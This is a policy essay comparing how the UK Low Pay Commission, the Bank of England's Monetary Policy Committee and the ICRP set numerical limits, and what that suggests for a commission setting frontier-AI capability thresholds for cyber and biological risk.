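Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan compared individuals with committees in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). They gave Princeton students two tasks. In one, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. The mix changed at an unannounced point, and the students had to notice and say which colour had become more common. In the other, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and had to respond to a shock they couldn't see directly. The students did both tasks alone and in groups, which decided sometimes by majority and sometimes unanimously.

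On average the groups made better decisions than the individuals, and they didn't wait for more data before acting. Groups that had to be unanimous were no slower, on this measure, than groups that could decide by majority. In a follow-up, *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan found that groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

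These results support giving the job to a committee, but they don't help much in choosing between the LPC's design and the MPC's. The students in each group shared the goal of a high score and saw the same data. If one student had earned money whenever interest rates fell, the group might have taken much longer to reach unanimity. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a committee of experts with a common goal than to a negotiation between unions and employers.

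A calculation that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet helps explain why groups do well. Suppose each of nine members has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a model is dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time. Without discussion, all nine would agree only about 1 per cent of the time, so a body that requires unanimity needs some way of persuading or pressing members to change their votes.

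The improvement from 60 to 73 per cent disappears if the members all make the same mistakes. This could easily happen on an AI commission. If all nine members relied on one company's test results and the tests had missed a dangerous capability, their majority vote would be no more reliable than one member's judgment. The commission would need members from different fields and, probably more importantly, more than one source of evidence.

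### Who would take the seats on an AI commission

If a government copied the LPC, developers would be the obvious candidates for the employers' seats. But a new minimum wage applies to every British employer, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and a threshold may affect just one of them at a time. If a commission had been asked to define "many" hardened systems when OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical threshold, it would in effect have been deciding about a single product. A member from OpenAI would have had a say in their own company's release, and a member from Google or Anthropic would have had a say in a rival's.

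An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could nominate somebody instead, as a retailers' federation did for one of the LPC's first members. But so few companies would be behind the nomination that this would make little difference. Even without a seat on the commission, the industry would still have influence if the commission depended on industry funding.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. The LPC could check what employers told it against pay surveys, workplace visits and research it paid for. An AI commission would need companies' test results and misuse records, as well as access to their models before release. This is a strong argument for legally requiring companies to hand over evidence, but it does little to justify giving them votes. They could instead appear as witnesses and comment on draft thresholds, and independent testers could check their results.

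The workers' seats would be harder to fill. Almost anybody could be the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered disease, and no organisation exists to bargain for them all. The LPC gives some hope, since its union members were also bargaining mostly for people outside their unions. But they were experienced negotiators backed by organisations with their own income. They also had some political weight, because a Labour government could not comfortably have ignored a TUC walkout.

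Hospitals, banks and electricity networks could take some of these seats, since they would suffer from attacks but also want access to the best models. Insurers might be useful because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, although they can protect themselves by refusing to cover it. Campaign groups pay more attention to rare catastrophes, but nobody elected them, and a minister could choose the most alarmed or the most relaxed of them.

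Deadlock on an AI commission would also help developers, because the companies' own thresholds would probably stay in force until members agreed on a new one. A developer with a veto could then get what it wanted by refusing to compromise. Unions and employers on the LPC have less reason to hold out, because the government would set the minimum wage if they failed to agree, and neither side could be sure of liking the result. An AI commission that required unanimity would therefore need a rule for deadlock, such as putting the independents' proposal into effect after a fixed period.

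### What AI experts said in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds. The researchers came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy group. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Of the respondents who gave their sector, between a fifth and just over a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 127 people answered the one on who should set thresholds.

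| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which is close to how most thresholds are set today, had the lowest score of all 98 statements. Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They still supported input from the companies, which scored 1.12, a little above input from the people most affected (1.04) and below input from academic institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28). The general public came last among these groups, at 0.66, and some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could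 contribute much.

The survey is good evidence that experts distrust thresholds written by companies alone, but much weaker evidence about what should replace them, so it gives only limited support to a body like the LPC. It didn't offer an independent commission of experts as an option, so respondents couldn't say whether they preferred one to a panel of stakeholders. The statement was easy to agree with because its panel included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Respondents didn't have to decide how many seats each group should get or what should happen when the groups disagreed. Many respondents also belonged to the sort of expert network from which a government would probably recruit such a panel. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative.

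### Bargaining or estimating

Members who represent interest groups know how a rule will work in practice, and they can defend the result to people who dislike it. In its 2019 history, the Low Pay Commission argues that evidence alone can't determine the right minimum wage, and that when employers and workers agree on a figure, both back the result. Ministers also support this approach. Kyle told the commission in March 2026 that everyone in government valued its "tri-partite model" and its recommendations "based on both evidence and consensus".

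Bargaining suits a minimum wage much better than a capability threshold, because the main question in setting a wage is how to divide gains and losses between groups represented on the commission. Suppose a commission has to decide what score on a laboratory-skills test indicates that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Members worried about safety propose 20 per cent, and the companies' members propose 60. They settle on 40, although no member has argued that the danger begins there.

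Averaging several honest estimates often gives a better answer than picking one, but opening bids in a negotiation are not honest estimates. A member who believes the answer is 35 per cent has a reason to say 20 if the other side is going to say 60. Experts who have no stake in the result have less reason to exaggerate when they vote.

Such experts would be difficult to find because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, used to work there, or hope to. The commission could bar current employees and shareholders and make members wait before taking a job with a developer, but it would lose some good candidates. It could also fill several seats with people who know the harms better than the models, such as virologists, computer security specialists and statisticians who study rare accidents. This mix of backgrounds would also make shared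 mistakes less likely.

Experts without a financial stake would still disagree about how cautious to be, and nobody would have elected them to decide. That is a serious objection if the commission also chooses how much risk is tolerable, but less so if the legislature sets that limit after hearing from companies, hospitals, unions and everybody else with an interest. The MPC is the better model for the technical work that remains. The commission could have nine experts, including some from outside its own staff, who vote under their own names and publish their reasons. It could also hold hearings and make visits, as the LPC does, without copying the LPC's mix of employer, union and independent members.

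Majority voting would need to change so that loosening a threshold takes more votes than tightening one, because a threshold that is too loose may allow irreversible harm. On a commission of nine, tightening could take five votes and loosening seven. But three members could then keep an outdated threshold in force and hold back useful products for years. The commission could limit this by giving each threshold an expiry date. Renewing it after that date would take five votes, and a temporary limit would apply until members agreed on a replacement.

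## How evidence becomes a number and how mistakes are found

However members reach agreement, the quality of their evidence limits how accurate their number can be. The LPC spends most of a year collecting evidence for one set of rates, while the MPC decides about every six weeks. Neither can be sure its number is right when it chooses it, so both need to find mistakes early enough to improve their next decision.

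### From written evidence to an hourly rate

The Low Pay Commission's (LPC's) cycle begins in April, when employers start paying the new rates. Its *LPC consultation letter 2026* (2026) set a window of 1 April to 26 June for written evidence on the 2027 rates. LITRG's *Low Pay Commission 2026 consultation* (2026), a submission from a group that works on low earners' tax problems, lists the main questions. The commission asked whether employers could afford a rate between £13.02 and £13.34, how the latest increases had affected workers and businesses, and how recent rises had affected younger workers' jobs. Publishing a provisional range gives employers and unions specific figures to dispute.

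Members also collect evidence in person. According to Brown, in its first ten years the commission held annual hearings with the main organisations and visited every region each year. Each commissioner went on about four visits a year, in small and changing groups. The commission often let pressure groups suggest which firms to visit, so members sometimes met those groups' most difficult activists on their home ground. This evidence is no use for estimating job losses, but members can learn from it what to look for. For instance, many small employers worried less about the level of the minimum wage than about local competitors who weren't paying it.

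Outside researchers work on narrower questions. The Low Pay Commission funded four projects for its 2025 round, including one by the consultancy Frontier Economics on whether the minimum wage raises prices. It also arranged to receive early results from a fifth project in time for the 2026 round.

The Low Pay Commission's members meet in October to choose the rates, and *LPC summary of evidence 2025* (2025) explains how they arrived at £12.71 for April 2026. Their remit required a rate of at least two-thirds of median pay, so they had to estimate what median pay would be in October 2026, a year after their meeting. They started from the annual pay survey, which put the median at £18.10 in April 2025. They used data on average weekly earnings to update this to August 2025, and then economists' forecasts of wage growth to project it to October 2026. Allowing for an error of half a percentage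 point in each year's growth, two-thirds of the result was between £12.66 and £12.84. The members chose a figure near the bottom of the range. £12.71 would be exactly two-thirds of median pay if the median grew by 5.3 per cent between April 2025 and October 2026, to about £19.07.

This calculation can go wrong in several places. The pay survey is annual, and the commission waits six months for the results. Weekly earnings are a poor guide to hourly pay in a recession, because employers cut hours more readily than hourly rates. Forecasters have also underestimated wage growth in recent years. Partly for that reason, the April 2024 rate fell short of the commission's target of two-thirds of the median. Inflation forecasts are no more reliable. In autumn 2025 the commission expected inflation of 2.0 to 2.1 per cent in the year to April 2027. A year later, as Cominetti notes, the OBR was forecasting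 3.6 per cent for that spring.

The next pay survey or inflation figure revealed each of these errors, so the commission could allow for them in its next recommendation.

### Why the commission began cautiously

In 1998 the commission had much less evidence. Brown recalls that members knew the pay surveys were poor, and that the surveys later turned out to be worse than anybody had thought. Statisticians replaced the main survey in 2004. Nobody had an empirical basis for predicting how many jobs a given minimum wage would destroy. Members didn't know until the eve of their first negotiation whether the government would keep the commission after its first report. The minimum wage barely kept up with prices for its first two years.

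The first worry was that the minimum wage would raise inflation. Some economic models assumed that a pay rise at the bottom would lead to matching rises far up the scale. The commission's research suggested otherwise, because low-paid people tended to work in small firms or firms with few layers of management, and they and their close colleagues were seldom in a union. Commission members discussed this with the MPC, which was also new and might have raised interest rates if it had expected a jump in wages. The first pay survey after the minimum wage began confirmed that it had little effect on inflation.

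Jobs then became the main concern. The commission funded more than seventy substantial research projects in its first ten years and investigated almost every harm that the data allowed. Treasury officials had the same official surveys and were wary of them, but they respected the academic economists whom the commission had hired. As those economists kept finding little or no damage, the government grew more confident in the commission's judgement. Brown thinks the commission was so anxious to appear cautious that it arguably neglected to study the minimum wage's benefits. That trade-off was probably worthwhile, because people are more likely to believe a body that reports no mistakes if it has searched hard for them.

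By 2003 the commission's members felt able to announce a bolder aim. They wanted the minimum wage to reach as many low-paid workers as possible without significantly harming the economy, and proposed several years of increases above the growth in average earnings. The minimum wage rose faster than average earnings until 2006. The commission had still found no significant evidence of job losses by then, but earnings forecasts had proved too high, and immigration from the EU's new members was changing low-paid work in ways that nobody had measured well. So in 2007 it recommended an increase smaller than the expected growth in average earnings.

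The commission was also lucky that the economy grew until 2008, and that retail and hospitality, which employed many of the workers affected, were adding jobs faster than the rest of the economy. If the minimum wage had begun in 2008, people might well have blamed it for a recession it had not caused.

An AI commission could copy the LPC's research programme, but it could not start with as little disruption. The LPC began cautiously, with a low minimum wage that most employers hardly noticed. A cautious AI threshold would delay products from the beginning, and the commission would have to defend those delays before it had much research or any track record.

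### How many jobs a pay rise costs

The LPC's preferred measure of job losses is the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in affected workers' employment divided by the percentage change in their average wage. The wage change includes only the part caused by the minimum wage. If the minimum wage rises by 10 per cent in a year when everybody else's pay rises by 8 per cent, the LPC counts only the extra 2 percentage points.

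Suppose a million workers receive that extra 2 per cent and 3,400 of them lose their jobs. Employment has fallen by 0.34 per cent, and −0.34 divided by 2 gives an elasticity of −0.17. At an elasticity of −1, the lost jobs would cancel out the group's gain in pay. The economist Arin Dube, whose 2019 review helped justify the two-thirds target, describes anything weaker than −0.4 as small.

In its 2026 paper on raising the target, the commission uses estimates from −0.72 to +0.47. The economists Butcher and Dickens devised the method that produced both the lowest and highest estimates, when applied to different years. The other estimates in the table come from a study by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), Dube's collection of 97 studies in nine countries, and the assumptions the OBR made when ministers announced each target.

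| Estimate | Own-wage elasticity | Change in jobs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Butcher and Dickens's method, 2015–2019 | +0.47 | +9,400 |
| Median of Dube's collection | −0.15 | −3,000 |
| IFS, 2015–2019 | −0.17 | −3,400 |
| OBR's assumption in 2020 | −0.3 | −6,000 |
| OBR's assumption in 2015 | −0.4 | −8,000 |
| Butcher and Dickens's method, 2019–2025 | −0.72 | −14,400 |

The commission puts most trust in the estimates of −0.15 and −0.17, although the IFS figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It attributes the −0.72 estimate mainly to the pandemic, which closed many of the restaurants, shops and leisure businesses that employ low-paid people. That explanation may well be right, but it also suits the commission, which is judging the effects of its own recommendations.

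Better data might have settled the matter, but fewer people answered the Labour Force Survey, the main source on employment, during the pandemic, and the commission still has no robust estimate for the years since. The minimum wage therefore rose from 60 per cent of median pay to two-thirds without anybody reliably measuring the effect on jobs. Assuming an elasticity of −0.15, the commission estimates that raising the target to 70 per cent by 2029 would mean 50,000 to 67,000 fewer jobs for people aged 21 and over. At −0.72, the loss would be nearly five times as large.

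The commission also makes a rougher check by comparing places with many minimum-wage jobs to places with few. If the minimum wage were destroying jobs on a large scale, employment should be doing worse in the places with many. But employment has grown faster since the pandemic in the fifth of local authorities with the most minimum-wage jobs, and it fell by less there in the year before the October 2025 meeting.

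Some harms never appear in employment figures. Workers have told the commission about lost paid breaks and pressure to work harder, and one American study linked higher minimum wages to more workplace injuries. The commission says these effects are much harder to measure than job losses, and even harder to predict.

### The dispute over young workers

In July 2026, Morning Star's *‘Go further,’ unions tell Burnham after data shows rise in youth unemployment* reported official figures putting unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds at 16.4 per cent, an eleven-year high. The minimum wage was an obvious possible cause, because between April 2022 and April 2026 it rose by 34 per cent for adults and 59 per cent for 18- to 20-year-olds, while average weekly earnings rose by 24 per cent.

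*Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?* (Cominetti, 2026) sets out the evidence that Cominetti had presented to the commission that October. The employment rate for 18- to 24-year-olds was almost 6 per cent below its 2019 level, compared with 1 per cent for people aged 25 to 64. Student numbers were flat, so more studying couldn't explain the fall. Migration couldn't explain it either, because young UK nationals had also been losing jobs.

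The other explanations are not much better. Young people's health has worsened, but too gradually to explain a sudden change in 2022, and hardly anyone was using AI chatbots at work then. Shops and hospitality firms, which provide two in five of young people's jobs, have been cutting staff. The cause might be online shopping, or the minimum wage making young workers more expensive. The IFS studied the recent increases in the youth rates and could not rule out that they had no effect.

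Employers and unions have been less hesitant. *Burnham eyes youth minimum wage rethink as jobs crisis bites* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was considering slower minimum wage increases for young workers. In October, IBTimes UK (2026) reported in *Equal Pay for Under-21s Faces Pushback* that nearly half of the employers in a survey by a recruiters' body expected higher costs if the youth rates moved closer to the adult rate. *Union Boss Warns Labour Not To Ditch Equal Minimum Wage* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reported in November that the head of one of Britain's biggest unions had warned the government not to retreat from equal pay.

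In its 2026 paper, the Low Pay Commission projected that aligning the youth and adult rates would eliminate 10,000 to 13,000 jobs among 18- to 20-year-olds, even if the adult rate stayed at two-thirds of the median. The projection used an elasticity of −0.25, drawn mostly from studies of American teenagers because Britain has no good equivalent. In November 2025 the commission had proposed moving 20-year-olds to the adult rate in 2027, if conditions allowed, but a year later it paused convergence altogether.

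After four years of large minimum wage increases, and with official statistics on millions of workers, economists still can't say whether the policy caused young people to lose their jobs, because too many other things changed at the same time. After a cyberattack, investigators would have the same trouble working out whether an AI model had made the attack possible or had only saved the attackers a few weeks.

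### Interest rates and the Bernanke review

The MPC has eight scheduled meetings a year and can call others in an emergency. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, it held two unscheduled meetings in less than two weeks and cut Bank Rate from 0.75 per cent to 0.25 and then to 0.1. The LPC's yearly cycle does not allow for such quick changes, and employers normally pay the April rate for twelve months whatever happens to the economy. An AI commission would need a calendar more like the MPC's, because developers release new models every few months and may discover a dangerous capability between meetings.

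Before each decision, the Bank's staff brief the committee on the latest figures for prices, pay, jobs and output. The Bank also has agents around the country who talk to businesses, much as LPC members do on their visits. Four times a year the committee publishes forecasts for inflation, growth and unemployment, usually covering about the next three years. It needs these forecasts because a change in interest rates can take up to two years to have its full effect.

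In May 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would rise to about 2.5 per cent at the end of the year. Inflation was above 5 per cent by then, so the forecast had failed before Russia invaded Ukraine. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after the invasion had raised energy prices.

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar errors. The Bank's tools were a more serious problem. Some of its software was out of date, and its main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, which staff had worked around with makeshift fixes and their own judgement. Such adjustments can improve a forecast, but they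 make it harder to work out afterwards why it was wrong.

Bernanke also criticised how the committee presented its forecasts. The main forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path investors expected, even when members disagreed with that path. He recommended giving this forecast less prominence and publishing scenarios to show what might happen if an important assumption proved wrong. His other recommendations were to replace or overhaul COMPASS, analyse past errors regularly, and drop the fan charts, which used shaded bands to show the uncertainty around each forecast.

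The Bank accepted the recommendations and began with the quicker ones. In May 2025 it published one scenario with weaker spending than in its main forecast and another with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 each member has explained their vote under their own name in the minutes. The Low Pay Commission notes that the Bank has also updated its short-term forecasting to produce a "nowcast", or estimate of current conditions, for the main labour market figures. Rebuilding the models and data systems will take longer.

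The committee raised Bank Rate from 0.1 to 5.25 per cent over fourteen consecutive meetings between December 2021 and August 2023, without waiting for better forecasting models. Critics thought it started too late, but its members could see from monthly inflation figures that they had to act. A commission with poor forecasts can still manage if it learns of its mistakes quickly. An AI commission would rarely get such a clear signal, so it would depend much more on the quality of its forecasts.

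### What makes mistakes visible and repairable

Both bodies usually move in small steps. The MPC most often changes Bank Rate by a quarter of a point, and the LPC spent its first years testing how employers responded to modest increases. Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, but they make the effects harder to see. Ordinary changes in employment over a year could easily hide the 0.34 per cent fall in the example above.

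AI developers can release a model in small steps, starting with a few trusted testers and gradually adding customers. They have less control over how much capability increases from one model to the next. A new model may be able to do something its predecessor couldn't do at all, in which case a commission can't first observe the effects of a weaker version of that ability.

The British bodies also see results often, because inflation and employment figures come out every month and cover millions of prices and jobs. Minor harms from AI, such as fraud and small cyberattacks, are common enough to count in a similar way. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and a decade without one proves very little. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 26 per cent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going ten years without one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Records of smaller incidents and near misses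 could help, but only if those events have the same causes as catastrophes.

The condition that AI most obviously lacks is public statistics. Employers fill in the pay survey, but the Office for National Statistics runs it, and no single firm can do much to change the median. Even so, the LPC depends on other agencies for its data. In January 2025 the tax authority dropped a plan to make employers report the hours their staff worked, and the commission said it was "very disappointed" and asked the authority to reconsider. Frontier AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. Even if governments made them report incidents and misuse in a standard form, it would take years to build a data series comparable over time.

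The last condition is that the body can undo a mistake. The MPC can reverse a rate rise at its next meeting. The LPC can't easily recommend a pay cut, but it can hold later increases below the growth in average earnings, as it did in 2007. Reversal is never complete, because neither body can revive a business that went bankrupt in the meantime.

Whether a mistake with AI can be corrected depends largely on how the company releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model within hours, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither. A commission could therefore treat a period of hosted use as a trial, and allow a company to publish the weights of a powerful model only after several months without serious trouble. Developers who publish their weights would rightly object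 that a few quiet months provide very little evidence about rare disasters, but the trial would at least reveal common kinds of misuse while the company could still respond.

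## From a tolerable risk to a number: radiation limits and AI thresholds compared

Radiation regulators also have to limit a harm that they can hardly detect at the doses they allow. Virtually all national regulations on radiation protection are based on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), according to ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007). ICRP is a private body with no legal power. An international congress of radiologists founded it in 1928, and it is now a registered charity run by a chair and twelve other members.

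### How the ICRP chose a limit for workers

In principle, setting a dose limit takes three steps. Somebody decides how much risk a worker may run each year, scientists estimate the harm per unit of dose, and the regulator divides the first figure by the second. Dose is measured in sieverts (Sv), a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) puts the harm at around 5 per cent per sievert, counting cancers and hereditary disease and weighting them by severity. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 for each year of work, the annual limit is 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02 Sv, or 20 mSv, which is the ICRP's actual limit for workers.

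The ICRP didn't set its dose limit this way, though it had tried something similar in 1977, when it compared the risk of fatal cancer in radiation work with the rate of fatal accidents in safe industries. The *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* abandoned this method, partly because safety standards vary between countries and over time, and partly because there was little reason to think society expects the same safety in every industry. Instead, the ICRP took four possible yearly doses and worked out what each would do to someone who received it every year from age 18 to 65.

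| Yearly dose (mSv) | Dose over 47 years (Sv) | Chance of dying from the radiation (%) | Total harm, including non-fatal and hereditary disease (%) | Average loss of life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 12 | 1.1 |

The ICRP then asked which row was just short of unacceptable. A worker exposed to the existing limit of 50 mSv every year would have a more than 8 per cent chance of dying from the job, and the ICRP thought most people would find that excessive, even if the death came late in life. It settled on about 1 Sv over a working life. It considered making that the legal limit, but a worker could then receive most of the dose in a few years, and employers would have to decide what to do with people who had used up their allowance. So it recommended an average of 20 mSv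 a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore results from the limit. It also describes the eventual harm from a year's exposure, since most of the deaths would come decades later, typically when people were in their late sixties or seventies.

Dividing a fixed tolerable risk by the estimated risk per millisievert would have given a similar limit. On the data available in 1977, a career at 50 mSv a year seemed to carry a 2.9 per cent chance of death. By 1990 the estimate was 8.6 per cent, so keeping the old risk would have meant a limit of about 17 mSv. But the ICRP's method helps any body that must defend its number, because people can argue about losing half a year of life more easily than about a probability of 0.001. The ICRP itself decided what risk was tolerable, although on Tucker's reasoning that decision belongs to a legislature.

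The ICRP found it much harder to say what was unacceptable for the general public, so it also looked at natural radiation. Leaving out radon, people receive about 1 mSv a year from natural sources, and at least twice that at high altitudes and in some geological areas. Hardly anyone thinks it unacceptable to live in those places, and the ICRP set the public limit at 1 mSv a year. At 5 per cent per sievert, each year of exposure at that limit carries a risk of 1 in 20,000.

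The ICRP says operators must keep doses under the limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. It credits this principle with reducing doses so much that the limit itself matters little in most situations. AI thresholds usually have no equivalent. A developer whose model falls just below a threshold may need none of the safeguards that apply just above it, so developers have a reason to keep their models slightly under the threshold.

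### The dispute over small doses

All these calculations assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. This linear no-threshold model extrapolates from evidence mostly on people who received larger doses, usually over a short time. The ICRP also assumes that a given dose causes half as many solid cancers when people receive it in small amounts. Without that halving, the yearly risk at the worker limit would be nearer to 1 in 500.

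Critics of the linear model think the body may repair the damage from small doses. If so, the model overstates the risk and makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. Their view is very hard to prove or disprove. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that researchers struggle at low doses to separate cancers caused by radiation from those with other causes. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv. The linear model predicts about five extra cases of serious harm, but roughly 4,000 of these people would develop cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by 50.

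In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear model and "adopt science-based radiation limits". McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported in July 2026 that the resulting proposal would drop ALARA but leave the dose limits unchanged, and that operators would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limits. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The NRC expected to finish its rule in the coming months, and in late August it was still preparing to drop ALARA (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*).

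The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change would only remove ambiguity and leave the limits unchanged. But the American limit for workers is still 50 mSv a year, which the ICRP judged too high in 1990. Under the linear model, a worker at that limit runs a risk of 1 in 400 for each year of exposure, and ALARA is a large part of the reason actual doses are far lower. The NRC also said that its limits were well below the levels associated with health effects. That is weak evidence that the limits are safe, because researchers would have trouble detecting an effect at low doses even if there was one.

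### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* proposes similar steps for AI. Once someone has set the limit on risk, researchers model how a capability could lead to harm. They use these risk models to find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and this becomes the capability threshold. They also use the same models to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit, and the developer must have those in place before going further.

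American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in this indirect way to decide which safety measures are adequate. Most other industries compare a risk estimate with the limit directly. In American aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

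Aircraft makers can test components until they fail and combine the results, but AI developers have no comparable way to measure how often a model will contribute to a disaster. This is why the GovAI paper recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions about AI without determining them.

### How the companies' thresholds differ

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to carry out these steps. They began with three developers' thresholds as of April 2026, which differ in both what they measure and how strict they are.

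| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI (High level, except for AI research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws |
| Biological weapons (lower threshold) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
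| Automated AI research | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These differences mattered that same month. In one cybersecurity test, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold.

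Companies with similarly worded thresholds may still decide differently whether a model has crossed them. All three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons concern help for people with limited skills or resources, but Anthropic said its own was too loosely specified for it to be confident whether a model had passed. It also said that many models already gave the "significant help" described in its higher threshold, for novel weapons, if the wording was read literally. It said it would probably revise that wording, and later did.

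### One cyberattack calculation

Anterola and colleagues put cyber thresholds on a common scale by estimating expected harm per year. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. They do this for ten types of attack and count only the harm that the AI model adds.

One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, where criminals lock up a firm's systems and demand payment. The starting assumption is 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. A model as capable as Mythos Preview is then assumed to increase attempts by 10 per cent, with 60 per cent of the extra attempts succeeding. The extra harm is 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

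That figure applies when anybody can use the model through the developer's servers. For other kinds of release, the calculation multiplies the figure by a factor for how much easier or harder the release makes it for attackers to use the model.

| Type of release | Multiplier for ransomware attacks on large companies | Extra yearly harm from these attacks | Extra yearly harm from all ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
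| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.009 | $108 million | $320 million |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $10 million |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point, a figure borrowed from the American state laws, where it refers to damage from a single incident. With public access, the model is far above this figure. To bring it below that, safeguards would have to cut attackers' use to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

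The paper repeatedly describes its parameters as its own illustrative estimates. It sets the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total without AI matches an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, which has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 per cent comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network. An earlier evaluation found three in ten, which would halve the $12 billion. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives a success rate of only 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

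Other choices push the figure up. The calculation counts only new attempts, so it leaves out existing criminals who start using the model. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 per cent, they would do another $20 billion of damage.

The conclusion about public access holds despite most of this, since the total is still $13.6 billion if global cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. It is less secure if the assumption that AI gives defenders no help is wrong. A model that can find flaws can also help companies fix them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The conclusion about vetted users is much weaker. If vetting let through ten times as much misuse as assumed, the harm would be $3.2 billion instead of $320 million.

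Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, rather than on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model succeeds within a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. The fixed budget matters because models do better when they run for longer, so one that fails every time on a small budget might succeed on a larger one.

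To avoid relying on a lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a single success puts the lower end of the type of interval they chose above zero. A model that succeeded once in ten attempts would have a lower bound of about 0.25 per cent and would cross the threshold. To rule out flukes, a commission would have to require a higher lower bound, say 5 per cent.

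### Too little evidence for biology

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a threshold for biological weapons. Their model multiplies the chances of success at each stage, from planning an attack to carrying it out. Suppose a novice has a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 per cent chance of managing everything after that, for an overall chance of 0.2 per cent. An AI model that made planning certain would raise the overall chance fivefold, but only to 1 per cent, because nearly everybody would still fail at the laboratory work. It matters more whether AI also helps with the practical stages, and existing tests provide the least evidence about those.

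Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no success rates to check their estimates against. The closest substitute is a trial in which people plan an attack's laboratory work with and without a model's help. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

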